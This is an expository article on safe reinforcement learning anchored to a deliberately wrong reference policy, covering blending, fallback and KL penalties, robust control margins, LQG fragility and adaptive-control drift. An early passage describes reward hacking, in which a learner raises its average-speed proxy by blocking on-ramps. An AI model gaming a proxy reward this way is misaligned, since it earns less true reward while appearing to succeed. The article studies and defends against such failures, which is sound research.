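# Learning safely with a reference policy that is known to be wrong

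## What a reference policy is and the ways it can be wrong

A reference policy is a fixed way of behaving that engineers use to limit what a learning system does. The system may stay close to the reference policy, add corrections to it, or return to it when a situation looks dangerous. Robotics, control engineering and language model training all use reference policies. Designers in these fields often know that their reference policy is crude, outdated or over-cautious, but it can still reduce harm while the system learns.

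In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) had a remote-controlled race car learn to reach a goal behind three tyres in a bounded arena without hitting them. It learned on the real car, where the motors respond late and position measurements are delayed. Before the first run, the researchers trained a driving policy in a simulator built from the physics of the car. That policy follows a conservative route, which reduces its performance. During learning, a newer, more ambitious policy drives. A program adds up the penalties so far in the run, forecasts those still to come, and gives control to the conservative policy if the total would pass a set limit.

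A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a|s) for action a in situation s. A conventional controller that always responds to a situation in the same way is a policy that puts all the probability on one action. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its policy by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts probability towards actions that led to more reward. The car's reward rises as it gets closer to the goal.

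Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want (the true reward), so they usually train on an imperfect measure of it (the proxy reward). *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of many human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute. Average speed is a sensible proxy because in ordinary human driving higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The proxy fails once a learner finds that it can raise the average by blocking the on-ramps. The paper defines this failure, called reward hacking, as raising the proxy reward while earning less true reward than a reference policy.

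Trial and error brings a second danger even when the reward is exactly right, because a learner has to try actions before it can find out that they are bad. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field to cover both the learning period and the deployment that follows. A car that crashes into the tyres for a week before it learns to drive perfectly is safe only in deployment. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore recommend measuring separately whether the final policy respects its safety limits and what the average safety cost was over the whole of training.

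*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports an experiment in which a simulated agent had to cross a slippery bridge. Q-learning, a standard method that starts with no knowledge of the task, crossed successfully about 415 times over 1,500 episodes and entered unsafe states about 990 times. An agent that began with some information about how its moves would turn out crossed about 385 times and entered unsafe states an average of 0.5 times per experiment. Counting only successful crossings would hide this difference in safety. The second agent started with beliefs about the bridge rather than a reference policy, so the results show how much prior knowledge can improve safety, but not whether a policy is a good way to supply that knowledge.

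### Four ways of attaching a learner

Anchoring is any method that ties a learner to a reference policy. Most anchoring in practice uses one of four methods. In the formulas below, π₀(s) is the action the reference policy takes in situation s, and f(s) is the learner's output.

Blending averages the two actions, with a weight λ on the reference policy relative to the learner:

a = [f(s) + λ·π₀(s)] / (1 + λ)

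*Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses this rule. If the learner outputs 20 degrees of steering, the reference policy outputs zero, and λ is 3, the car steers 5 degrees.

A residual is a learned correction that the system adds to the reference policy's action:

a = π₀(s) + f(s)

*Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) used this form on simulated robot arms. *Res-HIL* (2026) also uses it. Its robot runs a frozen policy trained on demonstrations, and a network computes the correction from inputs that include the frozen policy's action.

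Fallback leaves the learner in charge until a forecast of harm reaches a limit d, then switches to the reference policy:

a = f(s) if the forecast cost is below d, and π₀(s) otherwise

The race car works this way, but the idea is older than its use in reinforcement learning. Crenshaw (2008) describes a design that the computer scientist Lui Sha published in 2001, in which a system switches between a high-performance controller and a simpler one that engineers can vouch for.

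A penalty changes what the learner is trained to maximise, by subtracting a charge for distance from the reference policy:

maximise (expected reward) − β·KL(π‖π₀)

Here π is the learner's policy, KL is a measure of distance between policies, and the penalty strength β is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of that distance. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert gives this as the standard form for models that learn from human preferences. The reference policy there is usually the model before reinforcement learning began.

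These methods differ in when they act. Blending and fallback change the command that reaches the machine, so they can soften or stop a bad action on the first day of learning. A penalty acts only through training, where it discourages large departures from the reference policy on average but doesn't block any single action. A residual falls between the two. The machine starts out near the reference policy if the corrections start out small, but nothing in the formula itself keeps them small. Blending and residuals also need numerical actions, such as steering angles or forces, because actions such as words can't be averaged.

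### Measuring the distance

Suppose the car has two actions, going round the tyres and cutting between them. The reference policy goes round with probability 0.9 and cuts through with probability 0.1. The learner does each with probability 0.5.

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the learner's probability and the reference policy's, taken over what the learner does:

KL(π‖π₀) = 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

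The unit is the nat because the calculation uses natural logarithms. Swapping the two policies changes the result to 0.37, because the average is then over the reference policy's actions, and the reference policy seldom cuts through.

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, minus one, in place of its logarithm:

χ²(π‖π₀) = 0.5·(0.5/0.9 − 1) + 0.5·(0.5/0.1 − 1) ≈ 1.78

The difference between the two measures becomes plain when the reference policy cuts through less often and the learner stays at one half.

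| Reference policy's probability of cutting through | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.78 |
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 24.3 |
| 0.001 | 2.76 | 249 |

Each tenfold drop adds a little over one nat to the KL divergence and multiplies the chi-squared divergence by ten or more. *On Relations Between the Relative entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications* (2020) gives a general inequality between the two, KL ≤ ln(1 + χ²). Keeping the chi-squared divergence small therefore keeps the KL divergence small. The reverse does not hold, as the bottom row of the table suggests.

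Both measures can compare the actions of two policies one situation at a time, but actions also decide which situations come next. The occupancy measure takes this into account. It records how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there, over a whole run. Laidlaw and colleagues define it as

μ(s,a) = (1 − γ)·E[Σ γᵗ·1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a}]

where the sum runs over time steps t, the indicator 1{…} equals one when the policy is in situation s and takes action a at that step, and γ is a discount factor below one that gives later steps less weight. The factor (1 − γ) makes the whole measure add up to one.

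Let the car start in the open, and let it remain among the tyres for the rest of the run once it has cut in. At each step in the open, the reference policy cuts in with probability 0.01 and the learner with probability 0.1. Judged by their actions in the open the two are close, with a KL divergence of only 0.14 nats. With γ at 0.9, the occupancy measure looks quite different:

| | Reference policy | Learner |
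|---|---|---|
| In the open, going round | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| In the open, cutting in | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Among the tyres, either action | 0.08 | 0.47 |

A small change in action probabilities, repeated at every step, has taken the share of discounted time among the tyres from 8% to 47%.

### Four kinds of wrongness

A model, reward or policy is misspecified when its assumptions are false. It helps to classify a reference policy's errors by their effect on behaviour, because the same error can be harmless under one method of anchoring and disastrous under another.

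An inefficient reference policy is safe but slow. The race car's reference policy is inefficient, and the learner that replaced it ended up earning roughly twice the reward. Inefficiency does little harm under fallback, since the learner acts whenever the forecast allows, but blending with a large fixed weight can make the slowness permanent.

Other policies are miscalibrated, meaning that they take the right kind of action but by the wrong amount. Silver and colleagues took a controller that pushes a block to a target on a table, designed for a block with a sliding friction coefficient of 1.0, and ran it with the coefficient at 0.18. The arm still approached the block and pushed it, but the block slid off the table. Most of what such a controller does is worth keeping, so a learner that adds a correction to it has to learn only that correction. The controller would be a poor fallback in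 an emergency, though, because the emergency might be exactly the push that it gets wrong.

A blind reference policy gives almost no probability to actions that a good policy needs, a problem called lack of coverage. Penalties are especially sensitive to this. Lambert's derivation shows that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows with reward, so an action that starts at zero stays at zero however good it is. The guarantee against reward hacking that Laidlaw and colleagues prove also applies only if the learner does nothing that the reference policy never does.

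Whether a reference policy is blind depends on how it is attached to the learner as well as on the policy itself. A conventional controller puts all its probability on one action, so the KL divergence from it is infinite for any learner that ever does something else. A designer would have to add some randomness to the controller before using it in a KL penalty. Cheng and colleagues can blend a learner with such controllers directly, because averaging two steering angles requires no probabilities.

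The last kind of wrong reference policy is permissive, meaning that it gives non-negligible probability to harmful actions. A policy copied from records of human behaviour would be permissive wherever the records contain harm. A KL penalty does not discourage a learner from imitating that harm. If a reference policy takes a harmful action 5% of the time, a learner that does the same has a KL divergence of zero, and one that doubles the rate to 10% has a divergence of only 0.02 nats. Reaching 10% from a reference rate of one in ten thousand gives about 0.6 nats, nearly thirty times as much. The problem is more direct when the reference policy is used as a fallback, because a permissive policy may do the harm that it was called in to prevent. Wendl and colleagues therefore assume that their reference policy keeps within the cost limit in every version of the world consistent with the prior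 evidence, though they allow it to be arbitrarily slow.

A policy can be wrong in several of these ways at once, with different errors in different situations. For example, a cautious driver can be inefficient on an empty road and miscalibrated on a wet one.

### What "deliberately wrong" means

A reference policy is deliberately wrong when its designer knows of the error and either accepts it or puts it there on purpose.

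People usually accept a flawed reference policy because a better one would take more work. Cheng and colleagues point out that a good controller for a complex system can take a great deal of modelling, whereas engineers often know enough to write a crude one quickly, so they use that and leave the rest to learning. People may also accept a flawed policy for stability. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), the robot runs a frozen policy plus a learned correction, which the researchers multiply by a small constant to limit its size. They found that learning usually collapsed if the correction ever took the robot too far from the situations in its demonstrations. They concede that freezing the policy and keeping the learner near it may limit performance, but judge the added stability well worth the loss.

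Designers who deliberately introduce an error usually do so to make the policy more cautious. For their simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the reference policy on many variants of the simulator with different physical properties, and added a penalty to the cost wherever the variants disagreed about what would happen next. The resulting policy avoids those situations even if the real machine would be safe in them.

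An error in a reference policy is easier to plan for when the designer knows about it, because the designer can then say which direction it goes in and sometimes how large it can get. An engineer who installed the block-pushing controller believing the friction was 1.0 would have had the same controller, but nothing in it would have revealed the mistake before the first block fell. Wendl and colleagues make the known error explicit in their theory by starting from a simulator and a bound on how far reality may differ from it. They require a reference policy that is safe for everything within that bound. If reality lies outside it, the guarantee no longer holds and the policy's error is not the one they planned for.

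Most real cases are probably mixed. In the simulated version of the car task, the training model left out the interaction between tyre and ground, and the test model included it. A designer who makes that simplification knows that the policy will be wrong about skids, but may well not know how wrong it will be at a given speed.

A designer therefore needs to know when a wrong reference policy helps, when it biases the learner towards the policy's mistakes, and how much error is tolerable. A reference policy can help and bias the learner at the same time. Lambert reports that in training a language model to operate a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero. The developers of the language models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also train without a penalty towards a reference policy. Lambert's partial explanation is that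 rewards a program can verify are much harder to exploit than rewards learned from human preferences. This suggests that a reference policy is most useful where the proxy reward is least trustworthy. The amount of error that is tolerable depends on the method of anchoring and on which of the four kinds of wrongness is present, so it has no general answer. Control engineers have the most developed methods for calculating it, because they have long had to run machines on models they knew to be inexact.

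## Designing a controller on a wrong model and calculating what error it survives

In robust control, engineers start from a model they know is inexact, bound its error, and design a controller that works for every system within that bound. This controller can serve as a reference policy whose tolerance for model error they know before the machine runs. Its stability margin is how far the real system can differ from the model before the controller fails.

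A system with a single number for its state is enough to show the method. Let x be the machine's deviation from where it should be, and u the command:

x′ = x + b·u

Here x′ is the rate of change of x, and the input gain b sets how strongly the command acts. With no command, the deviation grows exponentially, like the tilt of a pole balanced on its end. The model assumes b is 1. The designer wants to minimise the total of 3x² + u² over time, which penalises both deviation and control effort.

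The best controller has the form u = −kx, where k is the feedback gain. Substituting it gives x′ = (1 − bk)x, so the deviation dies away only if bk is greater than 1. From a start at x = 1, the total cost is

J = (3 + k²) / (2(bk − 1))

and setting the derivative to zero gives the best feedback gain:

k = (1 + √(1 + 3b²)) / b

When b is 1, the feedback gain and the cost are both 3. Control engineers call this controller a linear-quadratic regulator because the system is linear and the cost is quadratic.

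### The small-gain condition

Suppose the true input gain is 1 + Δ, where Δ is the model's error. The machine then behaves like two blocks connected in a loop, one containing the model and its controller, the other containing only the error. The error block turns each command into an extra push that the model does not predict. This push changes the state, the controller responds with a new command, and that command also passes through the error block.

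If every trip round the ring makes the signal smaller, the disturbance dies out. Suppose the first block magnifies any signal by at most a factor of 1.5 and the error block by at most 0.5. Each trip then multiplies the signal by at most 0.75, and the sum of all the trips, 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …, is 4. The sum is finite whenever the product of the two factors is below one:

‖M‖·‖Δ‖ < 1

M is the block with the model and controller, and the double bars stand for the largest factor by which a block can magnify a signal. This is the small-gain condition, which George Zames proved in 1966 for systems that may be nonlinear or change over time. Each block must also be stable by itself.

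In the example, a steady push of 1 moves the state to 0.5 and the command to −1.5. Pushes that vary faster have less effect, so ‖M‖ is 1.5 and the condition allows any error smaller than 0.667. The true input gain can therefore be between 0.333 and 1.667. The direct calculation requires only that 3b be greater than 1, which gives the same lower limit but no upper limit. The small-gain condition sets an unnecessary upper limit because it uses only the size of the error, and here an error that strengthens the command does no harm. But it also covers errors that the direct calculation leaves out, such as an input gain that changes from moment to moment.

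The test can also cover a motor that responds late, approaching each commanded value gradually with a time constant τ. The error is then close to zero for slow signals and close to 100% for very fast ones, so a single bound on its size would be 1, and 1.5 × 1 fails the test. But the controller hardly responds to very fast signals. If the engineer compares the two blocks one frequency at a time, the test allows every τ below 1, the exact limit for this system. In practice, engineers therefore state the error bound as a curve over frequency. Cheng and colleagues rely on a robust controller of this kind when they prove that a blended learner is stable.

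### Margins that come with the regulator

Every continuous-time linear-quadratic regulator that measures the whole state has a guaranteed stability margin. The system stays stable if the true input gain is more than half the modelled value, with no upper limit. If the gain is correct, the system stays stable when signals in the loop lag by less than 60 degrees, or a sixth of a cycle.

Both numbers follow from one property of the optimal design. Let L be the factor by which a signal of a given frequency changes when it passes once through the controller and the machine. L is a complex number because the signal changes in timing as well as size. The system reaches the edge of instability when L equals −1, since the signal then returns at full size and sustains itself. For an optimal regulator, L is always at least 1 away from −1. When L is real, it therefore cannot lie between −2 and 0, so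 the input gain would have to halve before L could reach −1. When L has size 1, the points 0, −1 and L form a triangle with two sides of length 1 and a third of at least 1, so the angle between L and −1 is at least 60 degrees.

The guarantee is a minimum, and the example exceeds it by tolerating an input gain of one third and a lag of 70 degrees. The guarantee also depends on the controller acting in continuous time. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a discrete-time regulator that measures the whole state, yet its tolerance for a stronger input than it was designed for shrinks to zero as the penalty on control effort approaches zero. A digital controller that samples fast enough comes close to the continuous-time margins.

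### Understating the input gain on purpose

An engineer who fears that the true input gain is lower than the best estimate can design for a lower value. Setting b to 0.5 in the formula raises the feedback gain from 3 to 4.65. The new controller stabilises the system for any true input gain above 1/4.65, or 0.215, whereas the original needed a gain above 0.333. If the original model was right, the new controller's cost is (3 + 21.6)/(2 × 3.65) = 3.37, about 12% more than the optimum.

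| True input gain | Cost, designed for 1.0 | Cost, designed for 0.5 | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.00 | 3.37 | 3.00 |
| 0.7 | 5.45 | 5.46 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 12.0 | 9.29 | 9.29 |
| 0.4 | 30.0 | 14.3 | 13.9 |
| 0.3 | unstable | 31.2 | 23.6 |
| 0.2 | unstable | unstable | 51.5 |

The deliberately wrong design performs better whenever the true input gain is below about 0.7. At a gain of 0.3, the deviation per unit of time grows by about 10% under the original controller but shrinks by about a third under the wrong one.

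The direction of the error matters a great deal. Designing for an input gain of 2 lowers the feedback gain to 2.30. This raises the control cost by 6% if the original model was right, and it also reduces the safety margin, because the controller now needs a true input gain above 0.434.

Even an error in the right direction protects only against the danger the engineer had in mind. If the command reaches the machine after a pure delay, the original controller stays stable up to a delay of 0.435 time units, but the one with the higher feedback gain stays stable only up to 0.298. The higher-gain controller reacts more strongly, so a shorter delay is enough for its mistimed corrections to make the machine unstable. On a machine like the race car, whose motors respond late, delay could easily be the worse risk.

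### Estimating the state removes the guarantee

Most controllers cannot measure the whole state. They often estimate it with a Kalman filter, which uses the model to predict the next state and corrects the prediction with each measurement. A linear-quadratic regulator that acts on these estimates is a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, no other controller has a lower average cost.

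Engineers had hoped that some of the regulator's margins would carry over. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, proved that they do not, with an abstract that reads in full "There are none." His counterexample has two states and measures only the first:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + b·u + w

The same random disturbance w, with intensity σ, pushes both states. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q is the price of deviation. If the model assumes that b is 1, the optimal feedback gain is g = 2 + √(4 + q) on each state, and the filter corrects each estimate with a gain of h = 2 + √(4 + σ). Stability requires at least that

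1 + (1 − b)gh > 0 and g + h − 4 + 2(b − 1)gh > 0

The first inequality requires the true input gain to be below 1 + 1/(gh). With q and σ both at 60, g and h are both 10, so an input 1% stronger than the model assumes destabilises the system. The second inequality puts the lower limit at 0.92, whereas a regulator that measured both states would tolerate any gain above 0.2. Even in the best case, with q and σ close to zero, the tolerated gains range only from 0.875 to 1.0625.

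The filter uses the modelled input gain to predict the effect of each command. When the model is wrong, every command causes an error in the estimate, and the controller responds to that error with another command. Raising q increases g, and raising σ increases h. Either change shrinks the margin, although engineers had often treated both as rough ways to make a design less sensitive. Doyle concluded that designers must check the margin of each LQG controller individually.

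### Adding noise that is not there

At the end of the note, Doyle suggested a deliberate error as the remedy, designing the filter as if the machine had more noise than it does. Doyle and Stein (1979), in *Robustness with observers*, describe an adjustment procedure that, in the limit, gives a controller with estimated states the same loop response, and therefore the same margins, as one that measures every state. Control engineers call the method loop transfer recovery. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) traces it to this work and to earlier work by Kwakernaak on performance.

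The designer adds the fictitious noise at the point where the command enters the machine. A filter designed for heavy noise there gives less weight to its predictions of what the command will do, and more to the measurements. An error in the modelled input gain then does less damage. In Doyle's system, with q at 1 and noise entering only alongside the command, the calculation gives these ranges:

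| Noise intensity assumed in the filter | True input gains that are stable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 |
| 10⁶ | 0.52 to 6.05 |
| 10¹² | 0.47 to about 170 |
| Both states measured, no filter | 0.47 to infinity |

As with the understated input gain, the error has to be put in the right place. For example, Doyle's original disturbance pushes both states equally, and increasing it only shrinks the margin.

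The procedure makes the filter rely more on its measurements, so the filter passes more of their noise on to the motors. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues note that fictitious noise also worsens performance on the original objective once data are abundant. The procedure also cannot fully recover the margins in systems that first move the wrong way when given a command, because the controller cannot safely cancel that behaviour.

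### What model error costs a learner

A learner that estimates its model from data has errors that nobody chose. The simplest approach, certainty equivalence, is to fit a model and design the controller as if it were exact. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that the extra cost is then at most a constant times the square of the model error:

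J(learned) − J(best) ≤ C·ε²

ε is a bound on the error in the model's matrices, and C depends on the system. The result covers both measured and estimated states, but only once ε is small enough.

The square appears because cost is nearly flat around its minimum. In the one-state example, if the original model was right, understating the input gain by 10% adds 0.2% to the cost, by 20% adds 1.0%, and by 50% adds 12%. The margin responds much sooner, with the 10% understatement lowering the smallest tolerable input gain by about 5%, from 0.333 to 0.316. This is a strong argument for a modest deliberate error, since the first few per cent add almost nothing to the cost and still give a useful amount of tolerance.

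But the constant can be very large. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues studied a discrete-time system modelled on Doyle's, in which σ sets both the measurement noise and the penalty on control effort. Reducing σ a hundredfold multiplies the sensitivity to model error by about a thousand but hardly changes the cost of the best controller. They proved that no learning algorithm can avoid this sensitivity by making better use of its data. They also considered a learner that fixes one entry of the model at 1 + ε when the true value is 1, and estimates another entry from data. Its estimate of the second entry is correct in the long run, but its controller still has an extra cost proportional to ε² times the sensitivity, which more data of the same kind will not remove.

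Robust designs do better when the error is still large. Mania and colleagues compare their result with an earlier robust controller by Dean and colleagues, whose guaranteed extra cost grows in proportion to ε, but which survives larger errors. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compared three ways of using the same data when the whole state is measured:

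- Certainty equivalence uses the single best estimate.
- Robust control minimises the worst shortfall over all the models that the data have not ruled out.
- Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over a range of models.

For all three, the guaranteed extra cost falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of experiments, though the constant is larger for robust control. Robust control can need far fewer experiments before its guarantee applies, because it can stabilise the system with only a coarse estimate. The researchers' numerical experiments suggest that domain randomisation falls in between. Wendl and colleagues used a similar idea when they trained on variants of a simulator.

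These results favour a cautious reference policy early in learning. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues likewise note that their lower bound applies only after enough data have arrived, because before then an algorithm can perform reasonably well by ignoring the data and returning a fixed robust controller.

Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*, calculated how the balance changes over time. Their learner assumes that the true system is a mixture of a few known patterns, and estimates only the weights. The patterns are slightly wrong, so no set of weights is exactly right. Regret is the cost that the learner has accumulated beyond what the best controller would have paid. If ordinary disturbances reveal enough about the weights, the expected regret after T steps is at most

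c₁·log²T + c₂·δ²·T

where δ is the distance between the assumed patterns and the true ones. The first term is the cost of estimating the weights, which grows slowly because the learner can find them without adding noise to its commands. The second is the cost of the wrong assumption, and it grows at the same rate for as long as the learner keeps the assumption.

In a test on a simulated cart balancing a pole, the assumed patterns cut the number of unknowns from 20 to 5. With δ at 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, regret started well below that of a learner with no prior knowledge but later rose above it. The same happened when the patterns came from recorded data on five other carts, with δ at about 0.20. When the learner had to inject noise into its commands to find the weights, the advantage disappeared quickly even with δ at 0.05.

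All of this assumes that the errors stay within certain bounds. The theorems of Lee, Rantzer and Matni assume that δ is small enough for every new controller to be stabilising. Their simulations violated this assumption but still followed the predicted pattern. As a precaution, the algorithm returns permanently to its initial controller if the state or the feedback gains become too large.

### When adaptation uses up the margin

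A fixed controller keeps the margin the engineer calculated as long as the machine doesn't change. An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains while it runs, and can move them out of the safe range.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed this with a small example. The controller assumes a machine that responds gradually to commands, with the transfer function 2/(s + 1), and adjusts two gains until the output matches a desired response. (A transfer function describes how a system responds to signals of each frequency, represented by s.) The real machine also has some fast dynamics that the model leaves out:

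[2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)]

The extra factor barely affects slow signals, and a fixed controller would have stayed stable despite it. The feedback gain starts at a size of 0.65, and the machine stays stable for any fixed value up to about 17, a margin of a factor of 26.

In the first simulation, the desired output contained an oscillation at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the loop shifts a signal by half a cycle. The actual output's oscillation and the controller's gains grew steadily until the system became unstable. The system remained stable with a similar oscillation at 8 radians per second. Another simulation combined a constant desired output with a small disturbance at 8 radians per second. The output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation, but the feedback gain kept drifting until the controller failed. A constant disturbance eventually caused the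 same failure.

The drift comes from the rule that adjusts the gains. It multiplies the output error by a measured signal and adds up the result over time. If both contain the same frequency, their product can have a nonzero average, and the sum then grows without limit. The adjustment rule therefore has infinite gain, so the small-gain condition cannot be used to show that the controller tolerates any model error. Earlier stability proofs avoided the problem by assuming that the controlled machine never shifts a signal by more than a quarter of a cycle. Unmodelled fast dynamics will violate that assumption at some frequency.

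A smaller disturbance only postpones the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance left in the output, so halving that disturbance makes the system last four times as long. They concluded that the adaptive algorithms of the time were unfit for practical use. The journal version (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) came with an editor's note about the years of discussion the work had caused and a commentary by Karl Åström, whose self-tuning regulator was among the methods criticised.

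Researchers responded by limiting what adaptation could do. A timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists a series of robustness modifications after the example and, much later, adaptive controllers with guaranteed margins. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a projection, a rule that stops the adapted gains at the boundary of a region chosen beforehand. Their proof covers linear systems whose states are all measured. In Rohrs's example, a limit below 17 would stop the slow drift before the point of failure. It would not necessarily prevent the instability at 16.1 radians per second, which began while the gains were still well inside the stable range.

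*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Li, 2026) shows why a learner needs such limits even when its model can fit the truth exactly. In one example, the learner assumes that a disturbing force acts only in a narrow band of outputs, and has to find the band. At every step it guesses that the band is at the current output and applies a command to cancel the force. There is no force there, so the command doubles the output. The next guess fits all the earlier data perfectly, because the output has never had this new value before, and the output doubles again.

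Li proves that a broad class of nonlinear systems remains stable if the learner is given a bounded set that contains the true parameters and keeps its estimates inside that set. The proof also requires that commands can be calculated by inverting the model and that the inputs do not grow out of proportion to the outputs. The systems also remain stable with unmodelled dynamics if these are small enough. Part of the tracking error then vanishes with time and part remains, and the size of the remaining part depends on how wrong the model is.

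## Blending the learner's actions with a crude controller

A robust controller can serve as the reference policy in a blend, but a much cruder one may be enough, because a new learner's errors vary from one training run to the next and a crude controller's do not. Averaging their actions removes much of this variation but adds some of the controller's constant error.

### When a wrong guess improves an estimate

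Suppose a learner estimates the best steering angle for a particular bend. Its estimate is right on average but has variance v, because the data are limited. A fixed guess misses the best angle by b. If the guess has a share w in the average, the expected squared error is

(1 − w)²·v + w²·b²

The learned estimate alone has an expected squared error of v, so the average beats it exactly when

b² < v·(2 − w)/w

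Suppose v is 4, so the learner typically misses by 2 degrees. If the guess has a share of 0.8, it helps only if its error is below √6, or about 2.45 degrees. The guess can therefore be somewhat less accurate than the learner and still improve the result.

The best share is w = v/(v + b²), which reduces the expected squared error to v·b²/(v + b²). This is always less than v, so at the best share, a guess with any finite error helps a little.

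| Error of the guess (degrees) | Squared error with a share of 0.8 | Best share | Squared error with the best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.72 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 0.20 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 64.2 | 0.04 | 3.85 |

A guess that is off by 10 degrees makes the result 16 times worse than the learner alone at a share of 0.8, and about 4% better at the best share. But the best share depends on b, and a designer who knew the size and direction of the error could correct the guess instead.

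Statisticians have a way round this problem when they estimate several quantities at once. Charles Stein showed in 1956 that shrinking the estimates towards fixed guesses can lower their total error, and in 1961 he and Willard James published a simpler version, the James-Stein estimator. It sets the share of the guesses from the data:

w = (n − 2)·v / D

n is the number of quantities, and D is the sum of the squared differences between the learned estimates and the guesses. Poor guesses make D large, which reduces the weight given to the guesses. If n is at least three and the estimates have independent normal errors with the same known variance v, the total expected squared error is lower than that of the learned estimates alone, whatever the true values are. For ten bends with v = 4, the learned estimates have a total expected squared error of 40. The James-Stein estimator lowers it to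 about 14.6 if every guess is off by 1 degree, and to 39.0 if every guess is off by 10 degrees.

Only the total expected squared error is sure to improve. If nine guesses are exact and the tenth is off by 10 degrees, the total falls to about 32, but the expected squared error on the tenth bend more than doubles. This matters for safety because the tenth bend may be the one beside a cliff.

### Bias and variance in a blended policy

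Cheng and colleagues applied the same trade-off to whole policies in an algorithm called CORE-RL. The engineer first designs a reference policy from whatever is known about the system. In each training episode, the machine runs on the blended action, and the program records the situations, actions and rewards. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the learner. After training, the controller still blends the learner's actions with those of the reference policy.

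With a blending weight of λ, the reference policy's share of the blended action is λ/(1 + λ), so a weight of 4 gives a share of 0.8. In the steering example, the best weight is λ = v/b².

Cheng and colleagues want to reduce the variance between training runs. The learner estimates each policy update from limited experience, so two runs that differ only in their random numbers can end with very different policies. Blending scales the learner's output by 1/(1 + λ), which multiplies the variance from each update by 1/(1 + λ)². The proof assumes that updates are equally noisy with and without blending. In practice, blending also changes which situations the learner encounters, so the true reduction could be larger or smaller.

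Blending biases the system towards the reference policy. If the learner converges to the best policy, the blend's distance from that policy is at most λ/(1 + λ) times the reference policy's distance from it. The theorem measures distance by total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of actions. Its proof averages the two policies' probabilities, which would describe a system that picks one of the policies at random. CORE-RL averages their actions instead. The fraction is still correct if distance means the difference between the actions. For example, suppose the best steering angle is 10 degrees, the reference policy steers 0 and λ is 4. A learner that outputs 10 degrees then gives a blend of 2 degrees, which leaves 80% of the reference policy's error.

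A learner could remove this bias by overshooting, but it would have to output 50 degrees to make the car steer 10 degrees. If the steering is limited to 30 degrees, the blend cannot exceed 6 degrees.

With λ at 4, the blend has 4% of the learner's variance and up to 80% of the reference policy's bias. This can still reduce error when data are scarce. Suppose the reference policy is off by 3 degrees and the learner's variance is 100/n after n batches of data. The expected squared error is then 4/n + 5.76 for the blend and 100/n for the learner alone. After one batch, the blend's error is 9.8 and the learner's is 100. After ten, they are 6.2 and 10. The learner alone is better from the seventeenth batch onwards, and after a hundred batches the blend's error is nearly six times the learner's. The best λ falls from 11 after one batch to 0.1 after a hundred, which is a strong reason to reduce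 λ during training.

These results concern the policy, not its reward. A one-degree error may not affect the reward on a straight road but may reduce it greatly beside an obstacle.

### Keeping the machine within a region

If the reference policy is a robust controller, blending can also limit how far the machine strays during learning. Cheng and colleagues treat the learner as a disturbance acting on a stable system, much as engineers treat model error in small-gain analysis.

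In the one-state machine from the previous section, x′ = x + u with a feedback gain of 3, suppose the learner's command never differs from the controller's by more than 10. The blend passes on only 1/(1 + λ) of that difference, so the deviation settles within 5/(1 + λ). This limit is 5 if the learner acts alone and 1 if λ is 4. If the true input gain is 0.4 instead of 1, the limit at λ = 4 rises to 4. At an input gain of 0.3, the controller cannot stabilize the machine even on its own, so no blending weight gives a guarantee.

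For systems with several states, the theorem gives a region that the state x enters and never leaves:

‖x‖ ≤ (2/σ)·[ ‖P‖·C_D + ‖PB‖·C_π/(1 + λ) ]

The double bars denote a norm. The matrices P and B come from the controller's design, and a more robust controller has a larger σ. C_D bounds everything the linear model leaves out, and C_π bounds the difference between the learner's commands and the controller's. Raising λ shrinks only the second term. If the two terms are equal when λ is zero, raising λ to 4 reduces the region's radius by 40%, and no value of λ can reduce it by more than half.

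The theorem requires that the controller stabilises the machine in the part of the state space under consideration, and that the engineer can supply both bounds. It guarantees only stability, which is weaker than safety because an obstacle could lie inside the region. The smallest region is not always the best, because the best route for a task may be some distance from the reference policy's route, and a learner confined too tightly cannot find it.

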